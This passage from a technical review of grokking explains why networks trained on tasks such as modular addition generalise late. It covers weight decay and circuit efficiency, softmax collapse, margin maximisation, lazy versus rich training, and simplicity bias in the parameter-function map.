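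The starting weights matter even with long training. Networks retrained after generalising reached 70% accuracy with less than half the data needed when training from random weights. When Varma and colleagues compared the two kinds of start on small datasets, the networks that began with the general circuit always ended with the lower training loss, so those that began with random weights had not found the best solution available. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

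### The cleanup phase

The theory describes where training should end up. Nanda and colleagues followed how a network gets there, using the five frequencies of its trigonometric procedure. Deleting those frequencies from the logits leaves mostly memorisation, while keeping only those frequencies leaves the general circuit. Measuring the loss both ways throughout training showed three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The training loss falls whether or not the five frequencies are present, so the network is not yet using them.
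- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Deleting the frequencies does more and more damage on the training data, while the full network's loss stays flat on both training and unseen data. The sum of squared weights falls.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The sum of squared weights drops sharply, and the loss on unseen data suddenly falls.

The general circuit is therefore largely in place thousands of epochs before it shows in the test results. On AXRP, Varma attributes this delay to the memorising circuit, which gives high logits to wrong answers on unseen pairs, and these outweigh the general circuit's output. As weight decay removes the memorising circuit, the right answers get the highest logits. This happens earlier for some pairs than others, so accuracy passes through intermediate values, whereas in the lookup-table simulation it would jump from 0% to 100% as soon as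 the general table became the stronger one.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same phases on other group operations, the family that includes modular addition. In these tasks, the sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorisation and fell as the general circuit formed. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) also supports this picture, proving that after memorisation, training with weight decay approximately minimises the weight norm while keeping the training loss at zero.

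Weight decay may matter more for reaching the general solution than for keeping it. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), switching off weight decay after a network had grokked a task on sequences of brackets lowered accuracy by only 0.009. Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has some other effect that also favours the general circuit.

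### Circuits between memorisation and the general algorithm

Varma and colleagues state that their explanation relies on the available circuits forming two clusters with nothing in between. Circuits in one cluster memorise and are quick to learn, while those in the other generalise and are slow to learn but efficient. Modular addition seems to come close to this, but they expect realistic tasks to involve many families of circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. A language model, for example, needs spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and no single circuit gets all the training data right. Efficiency is then harder to define, because two circuits that solve different parts of a task can't be compared by the parameter norm they need for the same result.

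Heuristics are the obvious intermediate case, and the cost argument can be extended to them. Suppose a heuristic is right on 90% of examples and the network memorises the exceptions. In the earlier illustration, where each stored answer adds c to the squared norm, this combination costs

H² + 0.1cD

where H is the norm of the heuristic. The cost still rises with D, but only a tenth as fast as for pure memorisation. It exceeds the general circuit's cost when

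D > 10 · (1 − H²/P_G²) · D_crit

If the heuristic has half the squared norm of the general circuit, the general circuit needs five times as much data to win as it would against pure memorisation. If a heuristic of the same norm is right on 99% of examples, the general circuit needs fifty times as much. These estimates leave out the extra norm needed to override the heuristic on its exceptions, which would make the crossover happen with less data. They also ignore any mixing of the circuits, which could preserve part of the heuristic even after the crossover.

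Little direct evidence shows how far the competition between two circuits extends beyond small algorithmic tasks. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports a critical data size for film and business reviews as well as modular addition, using a training set-up chosen to produce grokking. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have so far failed. Efficiency could still have an effect in those settings, since a network with many intermediate circuits could improve gradually without a delayed jump.

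A set of heuristics that together cover every input is a harder case for the theory. Like the general circuit, it has no exceptions to memorise, so the parameter norm it needs does not grow with the dataset. More data would then not make weight decay any more likely to replace the heuristics. The outcome would depend on which solution produces its logits with the smaller norm, which need not be the one with the shorter description.

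## Whether falling parameter norm causes generalisation

In the runs that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the parameter norm dropped sharply just as accuracy on unseen pairs rose. The efficiency theory explains this, but the drop could also be a side effect of whatever makes the network generalise. Tracking the norm alone doesn't show which explanation is right. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks with two different activation functions grokked at nearly identical norms, although they reached them at different speeds. But in *Deep Grokking* (2024), the norms of networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers changed in almost the same way during training, although the networks generalised very differently.

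### Generalisation while the norm rises

Some networks generalise even though their parameter norm only rises, so generalisation does not require a falling norm. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) shows a two-layer network that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while its norm increased. Singh and colleagues also got general solutions without weight decay, with larger norms than at the start, and conclude that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling norm. But their networks learned from the output probabilities of a grokked teacher, which already contain information about the general solution. When trained without the teacher on 30% of the pairs, their networks grokked with weight decay but had not grokked without it after 15,000 steps.

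Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network on addition modulo 97 while penalising either the sum of the absolute weights, which favours setting many weights to zero, or the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices with few independent directions. Both penalties did so, and under the first the ordinary parameter norm grew while the network generalised.

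They also describe the task of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a limited set of linear measurements. Training with the absolute-value penalty recovers the list, but training with weight decay fails whatever the scale of the starting weights. So a preference for small norm selects the general solution only when that solution has a small norm.

But a rising norm doesn't by itself refute the efficiency theory. Without weight decay the logits keep growing, so the total norm can rise even while the network moves to a circuit that produces the same logits with less norm.

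### Softmax collapse

Critics of the theory still have to explain why networks trained on small datasets so often fail to grok without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace the failure to rounding errors in softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities:

1. The network gets every training answer right. From then on, multiplying all its logits by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any prediction.
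2. Growing all the weights in proportion has this effect in many networks, so the gradient increasingly points that way. For output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this pure scaling direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction.
3. The right answer's lead over the others grows. Its probability is 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of exp(wrong logit − right logit) over all the wrong answers.
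4. Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 1 + s rounds to exactly 1 once s falls below about 0.00000006. With 113 possible answers, this happens when the right one leads each of the others by about 21.4.
5. The probability is now exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0. The gradient on the right answer's logit is the probability minus 1, so it is exactly 0 too, and the example stops strengthening its own answer.

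In networks trained without weight decay, accuracy on unseen pairs sometimes began to rise, then stopped rising when this collapse set in. The rise stopped later with 64-bit numbers. With small enough datasets, the collapse came before accuracy on unseen pairs improved at all. When Prieto and colleagues deliberately set the right answers' gradients to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

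They then removed the problem in two ways. First, they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly, and called the result StableMax. With 40% of the pairs modulo 113 and no weight decay, networks that had been stuck at chance grokked when they used StableMax, while their norm rose substantially.

The second removed the pure scaling direction from every update. If θ is the list of all weights and g the gradient, the network follows only

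g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

which is the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps, with no memorising phase first. In plain gradient descent, a step at right angles to the weights can't shrink them. By Pythagoras, it adds the square of its own length to the squared norm. This is about the clearest evidence that generalisation doesn't need a falling norm.

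On this account, weight decay helps because it pulls the weights back along the same scaling direction. The account would also explain why shallow networks can grok without weight decay when they train on squared error, since outputs that keep scaling up eventually overshoot the targets. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in those settings.

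*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) repairs the formula directly, by calculating the right answer's gradient as −s/(1 + s) so that a tiny s isn't lost to rounding. The paper also finds that collapse can reduce accuracy as well as stall training. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. This average decays while the gradients are close to zero, so when they grow again the network takes a huge step. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, such a step cut accuracy on unseen pairs from 61% to 23%. With the repaired formula, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

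These experiments show that rounding can block generalisation, but they don't show that weight decay helps only by preventing this. Singh and colleagues also used StableMax, but their networks without a teacher still needed weight decay to grok in the time allowed. Removing an obstacle also doesn't explain why gradient descent, once it can continue, moves towards the general solution.

### Margin maximisation

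One candidate is a preference built into gradient descent itself. An example's margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one. Logits in an L-layer network with no bias terms typically grow as the L-th power of the weights, so a fair comparison between solutions has to allow for their size:

normalised margin = (smallest margin on the training data) / P^L

where P is again the parameter norm. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li that gradient descent on such networks keeps pushing this quantity up after every training answer is right, with no penalty on the weights.

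Suppose a two-layer network can reach a margin of 1 with a general solution of norm 1 or a memorising solution of norm 2. Their normalised margins are 1 and ¼. If the norm grows to 4 in both cases, the margins become 16 and 4, and the loss on an example with one serious wrong answer is about 0.0000001 for the general solution and 0.02 for the memorising one. The general solution's relative advantage in loss increases as the weights grow.

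Maximising the margin for a given norm selects the same solution as minimising the norm for a given margin. Margin maximisation therefore ranks solutions much as efficiency does, except that it depends on the worst example, whereas efficiency depends on the average logit. Margin maximisation can favour the general solution even while the total norm rises, which would explain many of the counterexamples above.

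Margin maximisation can be an extremely slow replacement for weight decay because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, and in finite precision softmax collapse can stop it. The proof also doesn't establish which solution has the larger normalised margin on a particular task. If memorising needs a smaller parameter norm to produce the same logits, as Varma and colleagues expect for very small datasets, margin maximisation should favour memorising.

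### Holding the norm fixed

One can test the norm's role directly by controlling it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on addition modulo 59 without controlling the norm, and recorded its value when the networks grokked. They then repeated the training, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

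| Norm, as a multiple of its natural value at grokking | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so generalisation requires neither a particular norm nor a fall in norm. But each extra 10% of norm roughly doubled the wait before generalisation, until the growth slowed at the top of the range. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside a network so that the size of earlier weights matters much less, largely removed the norm's effect on the wait.

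This is good evidence that the norm affects when these networks generalise, but weaker evidence about why they arrive at the general solution. With the total norm fixed, a more efficient circuit still produces larger logits from the same norm, so circuits can still compete.

Several papers from 2026 derive the length of the delay under free training. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, give

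delay ∝ (1/ηλ) · log(P_mem² / P_post²)

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, and P_mem and P_post the norms after memorising and after grokking. With ηλ = 0.001 and the ratios of squared norms they measured, 7.5 to 28.5, this comes to roughly 2,000 to 3,400 steps, up to a constant factor. The derivation assumes weight decay, a network that behaves almost linearly near the memorised solution, and a memorised solution with the larger norm. It therefore takes for granted the preference that is in dispute.

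Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, gets a similar law for linear models trained on squared error, and says that it doesn't cover grokking without weight decay. Kim's mechanism is more specific than a falling total norm. Moving the weights in some directions changes the outputs on unseen inputs but not on the training data. The training loss has no gradient in these directions, so only weight decay removes the weight components that memorising left there, and it does so slowly.

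### Which solution the learning rule selects

Sager and colleagues measured something close to this in nonlinear networks by comparing learning rules. A learning rule here combines a method for computing each weight's learning signal with an optimiser that applies it. On addition modulo 31, networks trained with standard gradients grokked under Adam and most other optimisers. Networks trained with three rules that distort the gradient, for example by sending error signals back through fixed random weights, fitted the training data but stayed near zero accuracy on unseen pairs for 15,000 epochs.

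They also added a push at right angles to the true gradient. Networks still grokked if the push changed at every step or faded with the training loss, but only memorised if it stayed constant. The final norm of the weights along directions that leave the training outputs unchanged averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that led to grokking, and between 26 and 135 for those that led only to memorisation.

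This supports the weight-decay account, because a constant push can maintain weight that decay would otherwise remove. It also suggests that the total norm is the wrong measure. But even the narrower measure did not predict the outcome among runs with the same rule.

All the rules that grokked produced the same algorithm, but the number of neurons running it varied, as in the comparison of 154 and 254 effective neurons. Sager and colleagues found that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large relative to the parts of its update that ignore the gradient, such as weight decay. The ordinary network used nearly all its neurons when it first fitted the training data, and the effective number fell by about 40% before it generalised. Scaling each neuron's weight decay to its gradient kept almost all neurons in use.

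The smaller circuit could lose 62% of its neurons, least important first, and stay above 90% accuracy, while the spread-out version could lose only 20%. It also adapted to subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out version. But the small circuit here is largely a product of the optimiser, and the network can generalise almost as well without such a circuit.

### Whether lower rank comes first

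Rank is another measure of compactness. It counts the independent directions that a weight matrix uses, and effective rank counts directions with small singular values less. Some researchers have proposed that pressure towards low rank causes grokking, because effective rank falls at around the same time.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, studied 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. All of them memorised the training pairs within 250 steps, but they reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs between step 6,500 and step 21,000. Whether a model reached 95% early or late, the effective rank of one main weight matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps afterwards. The fall usually began before accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95%, but in 28 of the 29 runs it began only after that accuracy had passed 10%. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports a much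 longer lag, about 20,000 steps, for the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a list of values.

Timing alone can't rule out a cause, because the general circuit starts forming well before accuracy rises. Mehendale and Chopra therefore also capped a matrix's rank from the start of training by writing it as the product of two narrower matrices. Writing a matrix as a product changes training even without a cap, so they compared the capped runs with runs in which the product didn't limit the rank.

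| Maximum number of directions | Runs that grokked, embedding capped | Runs that grokked, middle-layer input weights capped |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When the embedding's rank was capped, 15 of 20 runs failed to grok, even though a finished network needs only about eight directions there. The results are noisy, and some of the 15 may only have been slow, since the uncapped runs already took about 18,000 steps. Still, imposing low rank early didn't help, as it should have if low rank caused generalisation.

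Mehendale and Chopra conclude that falling rank is a sign of grokking, not its cause. That seems right when low rank is imposed from the start, but a network may need spare directions to find the general solution and only later discard them. Gentle pressure towards low rank could still help at that later stage. Notsawo and colleagues induced grokking with a nuclear-norm penalty, which applies such pressure. Mehendale and Chopra found that the same kind of penalty delayed grokking from about 12,700 steps to 16,200, but in a network that already grokked without any penalty.

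### Whether several forces add up

Varma and colleagues defend their theory by suggesting that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of weight decay and any other effects that favour the general circuit, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent. Grokking would then slow down as weight decay weakens but still happen at zero weight decay, whereas a delay inversely proportional to weight decay would become infinite.

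This reply is plausible because margin maximisation favours roughly the same circuits as weight decay. But a defender of the efficiency explanation can attribute any contrary result to some additional pressure, so experiments without weight decay need to track the normalised margin instead of the raw norm. If efficiency drives the change, the normalised margin should rise as the general circuit takes over, and holding it down should delay or prevent generalisation.

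Ungrokking, the return to memorised answers when training continues on a small subset, offers a sharper test. Researchers could repeat the experiment without weight decay, using the repaired softmax formula so that rounding can't interfere. If margin maximisation alone can select the circuit that needs less parameter norm, memorised answers should still replace the general circuit's, probably more slowly. If the general circuit persists through very long training, weight decay probably caused the switch in the original experiment.

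## Whether compact algorithms require rich training

Weight decay and margin maximisation can only favour solutions that training reaches. In lazy training, a network's internal features barely change, so it may never reach a solution that computes the answers by a new procedure. Rich training reshapes the features for the task. Several papers explain grokking as a late switch from lazy to rich training.

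### Fixed and moving features

While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, a linear approximation describes the network's output f on an input x:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) gives the rate at which the output on x changes with each weight. In the lazy regime, these rates stay nearly constant during training, so they act as fixed features of the input, and training only sets how much of each to use.

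The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs through their lists:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A gradient step on x′ changes the output on x in proportion to the kernel K(x, x′). A lazy network therefore responds to a new input according to its similarity to the training examples, as measured by the kernel set by the random starting weights. In the rich regime, the kernel changes during training.

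A one-weight network shows what decides the regime. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a target output of 1. The kernel is 4α²w². If α = 1, training has to raise w² from 1 to 2, which doubles the kernel. If α = 100, w² only has to reach 1.01, and the kernel rises by 1%. With α back at 1, three other changes have the same effect:

- The target is 0.01 instead of 1.
- The weight starts at 10 and the output is w² − 100.
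- The output is the sum of 100 such terms, so each weight has to do only a hundredth of the work.

So large outputs, small labels, large starting weights and wide layers all make training lazier, at least under common ways of setting up a network. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that a large enough output scale can make essentially any model with adjustable parameters lazy if its output starts near zero. With squared error, multiplying the output by α makes it change α² times as fast, so researchers usually divide the learning rate by α² to compensate.

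### Grokking as late feature learning

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues argue that a network first fits its training data with its initial features, and generalises once it has learned better ones. They expect generalisation to lag behind fitting when the initial kernel suits the task poorly, training starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalise but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

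Their main example is a function of D input numbers, y = ½(β·x)², where β is an unknown direction. A general quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 coefficients, but this one needs only the 100 numbers in β. The network is

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

where N is the number of neurons and ε sets how much the initial kernel favours quadratic functions. That kernel responds much more strongly to linear functions than to quadratic ones. A lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn the target, while a rich one can manage with a number proportional to D. For 100 inputs and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 100.

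Between those two amounts, the network grokked without weight decay. It first fitted a linear function to the data, which raised the test loss because the target has no linear part. Later the neurons' weights lined up with β and the test loss fell.

Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. Kumar and colleagues also varied how well the labels suited the initial kernel by using the kernel's eigenvectors as labels. These eigenvectors are patterns of outputs, ranked by how readily the kernel learns them. The network generalised immediately on the 1st, grokked on the 70th and, with the data it had, never generalised on the 100th. In the quadratic task, networks with worse initial features could end with a lower test loss, because they had to learn new features.

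### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that lazy training needs far more data than rich training to learn modular addition. The inputs are arbitrary symbols, and the random starting weights are drawn the same way for every symbol, so consistently renaming the numbers in the training data leaves the trained network the same apart from the renaming. Learning addition is therefore exactly as hard as learning any scrambled version of the addition table.

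That symmetry holds for rich training too. But in a kernel method the kernel is fixed before training, and with n training examples the method can only combine n similarity functions, which are too few to fit all the scrambled tables. For some constant C, any such symmetric kernel method trained on fewer than Cp² of the p² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of always outputting zero. A wide enough network in the lazy regime can still fit every training pair, so it can memorise without generalising.

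The second half of the proof shows that a two-layer network that squares its hidden values generalises from roughly p^(5/3) pairs if it fits the training data with nearly the largest margin possible for the size of its largest weight. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 21% of the table at modulus 113 and 10% at a modulus of about 1,000.

Each half of the proof leaves a gap. A large squared error does not guarantee wrong answers, because the right answer could still have the highest score, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave that question open. They also don't prove that gradient descent finds the large-margin solution. In a version of the task with squared error, their networks did find suitable weights when training included a very small penalty on the largest weight. The guarantee covers only solutions that satisfy the margin condition, so it does not apply to every network that leaves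 the lazy regime.

### When the switch happens

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove when the switch occurs for networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. If the starting weights have scale α and the decay strength is λ, the weights shrink roughly as

α · e^(−λt)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data, so the features hardly move. The scale falls to about 1 at t = (log α)/λ, and fitting the data then takes real changes of direction. Shortly before this time, the network matches the best solution available to its initial kernel. Shortly after, it approaches a solution that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin or, with squared error, the smallest norm.

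The theorem assumes smooth networks whose outputs scale as a fixed power of the weights and are zero at the start of training. It describes the limit of very large starting weights and infinitely small steps. A solution can meet the first-order conditions without being the best one.

Their clearest example is a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of the entries visible. According to the theory, a network in the lazy phase reproduces the visible entries and their mirror images and fills in zero everywhere else, so it does little more than memorise. The compact solution is a list of 97 numbers whose pairwise products give the whole table. Training fitted the visible entries within about ten steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million.

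### How weight decay can drive feature learning

A network that already fits its data seems to have little reason to change its features. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose that weight decay supplies one, because it stops the network from fitting the targets exactly. They analyse squared error and split the target into the directions of the kernel. If Λ is the kernel's strength in one direction, a two-layer network with a fixed kernel settles with this fraction of the target missing:

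2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

With λ = 0.01, a direction of strength 1 is missing 2% of its target, and one of strength 0.01 is missing 67%. The network can have perfect training accuracy and still have large errors in the directions its features represent badly.

These errors then act on the kernel. For one direction that the task needs, the approximate equation is

dΛ/dt = 2λ · [ ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ ]

where y is the size of the target in that direction and a is how much correcting the error strengthens the kernel there. The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the error, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. Accuracy can jump even though Λ grows smoothly, if many unseen examples switch to the right answer at similar values of Λ.

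Stronger decay speeds up the process because of the leading factor of λ, and the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. But stronger decay also lowers the level at which Λ settles. If ay = 1, this level is 0.99 for λ = 0.01 and 0.41 for λ = 1, so a model trained with λ = 1 would never generalise on a task that needs a strength of 0.5.

Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and decay strengths. The time to generalise followed the predicted scaling, and 1,890 transformer runs gave similar results. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Kim's linear models show the same timing even though their features never change. More specific evidence comes from a network trained on addition modulo 97. The wave patterns that the task requires kept growing stronger in the kernel long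 after training accuracy had levelled off.

The theory also assumes that *a* is positive and roughly constant, and that one direction evolves without much interference from the others. It can't explain grokking that occurs without weight decay, including Kumar and colleagues' examples.

### Whether the early phase is really lazy

Mohamadi and colleagues measured the kernel of two-layer networks directly. It hardly changed until the networks had fitted the training data, and then it changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training.

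The evidence from transformers is less clear. Kumar and colleagues made grokking disappear in the modular-addition transformer by reducing the output scale α. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) object that dividing the learning rate by α² makes sense for plain gradient descent on squared error, but not for this experiment. The experiment used AdamW, which already divides out the overall size of the gradient, so at α = 0.15 the rule would make the steps about 44 times larger. It would also strengthen weight decay, which AdamW multiplies by the learning rate. When they kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed and larger α led to faster generalisation. This seriously weakens the output-scale experiment as evidence about transformers, but doesn't affect the results for squared error.

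They also found that the transformer's features changed throughout training. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by separating a network's final layer, which produces the answer, from the layers that build its representation of the input. On modular addition, permutations and a parity task, the representation improved slowly but steadily before grokking, while the final layer had already adapted to the training examples. They also argue that a case of grokking on handwritten digits, which Kumar and colleagues count as support, is an artefact of an unusual training set-up that first made the representation worse.

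A strict switch from no feature learning to feature learning is therefore too simple an account. The timing also depends on what counts as the switch, because Nanda and colleagues' transformer began to form its trigonometric circuit thousands of epochs before its accuracy on unseen pairs rose.

### Generalising with fixed features

A lazy network cannot build a new intermediate step, because its features stay as they were at the start. It can still generalise if those features already suit the task, as they did for Kumar and colleagues' first eigenvector. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) argues that lazy training can even work better than rich training for images in fully connected networks, where every neuron in a layer receives all the outputs of the layer before. Small, smooth distortions of an image rarely change what it shows, so a network's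 predictions should change little under them. Rich training concentrates on a few features and gives predictions that change more under such distortions than those from lazy training.

But rich training can make better use of extra data. In one comparison in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples under rich training and to the cube root under lazy training. Ten times as much data would divide the error by about 3.2 under rich training and 2.2 under lazy training.

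The case that features must change is fairly strong for tasks like modular addition, where the initial features are a poor match. Consistent with this, Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent networks learned the general procedure only when their starting weights were small enough. Pracher and colleagues also cite work by Mallinar and colleagues (2025) on kernel machines that learn their features from the data. These machines grok modular arithmetic too, and the useful features appear after the training loss has vanished. The task therefore seems to need a changing kernel, but the change doesn't have to come from gradient descent on a neural network.

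### Rich training that learns the wrong features

Rich training also has its own biases, which can be wrong for the task. Lyu and colleagues show this with a simple network that can only learn linear rules. When the label depended on 3 of 100,000 inputs, the network grokked from 256 examples. The late phase of training favours rules that use few inputs. By standard bounds, such a rule needs on the order of 100 examples here, compared with 300,000 for the rule that the initial kernel favours.

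They then made the label depend on a random combination of all the inputs, with a wide gap between the two classes, so that the initial kernel's bias suited the task. The network reached 100% test accuracy early, but with further training its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. They call this misgrokking. In the late phase, the network had replaced a rule that worked with one that fitted the same training data using fewer inputs.

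In Singh, Misra and Orvieto's transformers, features changed from the start, but the networks still memorised first. While memorising, they relied heavily on the overall size of the values entering the middle layer. Applying layer normalisation to those values prevented this, and the networks generalised faster than with any other placement of layer normalisation tested in the main experiment.

Rich training can also strengthen a network's preference for easy patterns. In *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) trained pairs of image networks from the same starting weights, one normally and one with α = 100 to keep it lazy. The lazy network learned more slowly, so they compared the two at equal training progress. With 15% of the labels wrong, the rich network spent more of its training on the correctly labelled images before it began to memorise the wrong labels, and it reached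 a lower test loss. But they report the same preference when the easy examples are those that a misleading feature happens to classify correctly, so rich training can also favour a shortcut.

A learned feature can be a heuristic, like the four-bit parity in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. The networks had to learn from data how to combine several inputs to compute that parity, as they did for the rule that always held.

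## Whether most parameter settings give simple functions

The arguments so far concern what training does to a network, but another concerns the network before training. If most settings of the weights compute simple functions, even a training method with no bias for or against them would tend to find one.

### The parameter-function map

*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the map from each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others. P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f.

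They argue that P(f) is high only for functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. No general method can calculate K, so researchers instead use Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression and roughly counts the new patterns in a string read from left to right. A row of zeros scores very low and a row of coin flips scores high. To score a function, researchers list its outputs for all inputs in a fixed order and measure the resulting string.

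The proposed relation is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

### Where the bound comes from

The bound comes from the coding theorem, a result about random programs. If coin flips decide each bit, a particular program of l bits turns up with probability 2^(−l), so an output whose shortest program has K bits has probability at least 2^(−K). Leonid Levin proved the harder half of the theorem, that the probability can't exceed 2^(−K) by more than a constant factor.

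A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for any fixed map that is itself simple to describe:

1. Run the map on every possible input. This gives the probability P of every output, and the instructions for doing it are short.
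2. Give each output a code word, with shorter ones for more probable outputs. A standard code uses about 1 + log₂(1/P) bits.
3. The instructions and the code word together describe the output completely, so K can't be longer than the two combined.

An output that turns up once in 1,000 draws therefore has a description of about 11 bits plus the fixed length of the instructions, so any output with a high probability must be simple. The proof applies to true Kolmogorov complexity. The evidence for using Lempel–Ziv complexity instead comes from experiments that Dingle and colleagues ran on systems as different as RNA folding and a model of financial trading.

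The bound is only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats having many simple but improbable outputs as a normal sign of simplicity bias. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* attributes such outputs to unusually simple inputs, which limits their total probability because most inputs are complex.

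The bound also does not show that a network has any bias. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that it only gives the direction of the bias if there is one. They then prove that a bias exists in the perceptron, a single neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. With n binary inputs and random weights drawn symmetrically around zero, the number of input combinations that give a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1.

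With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one combination, and they share another 1/128. Many more functions output 1 for half the combinations, but they also share only 1/128. So the most probable functions under random weights are constant or nearly constant. In very wide networks, adding layers of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative, strengthens this tendency.

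### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

Instead, some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed

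1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

with no constants to adjust. If this holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion samples can confirm only about the first ten. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The distribution of the random weights made very little difference, and other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

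Ordinary networks all have this bias, so the experiment can't show that the bias is what makes them generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened the bias by using larger random weights in networks with tanh neurons, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. Larger weights lead to a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The researchers trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64.

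The chaotic networks made many more errors than those with ordinary weights when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions fitting the training data did no better than chance. Larger weights also reduced accuracy on handwritten digits and photographs.

The chaotic networks were still strongly biased. Their simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−αK), then all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to

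2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

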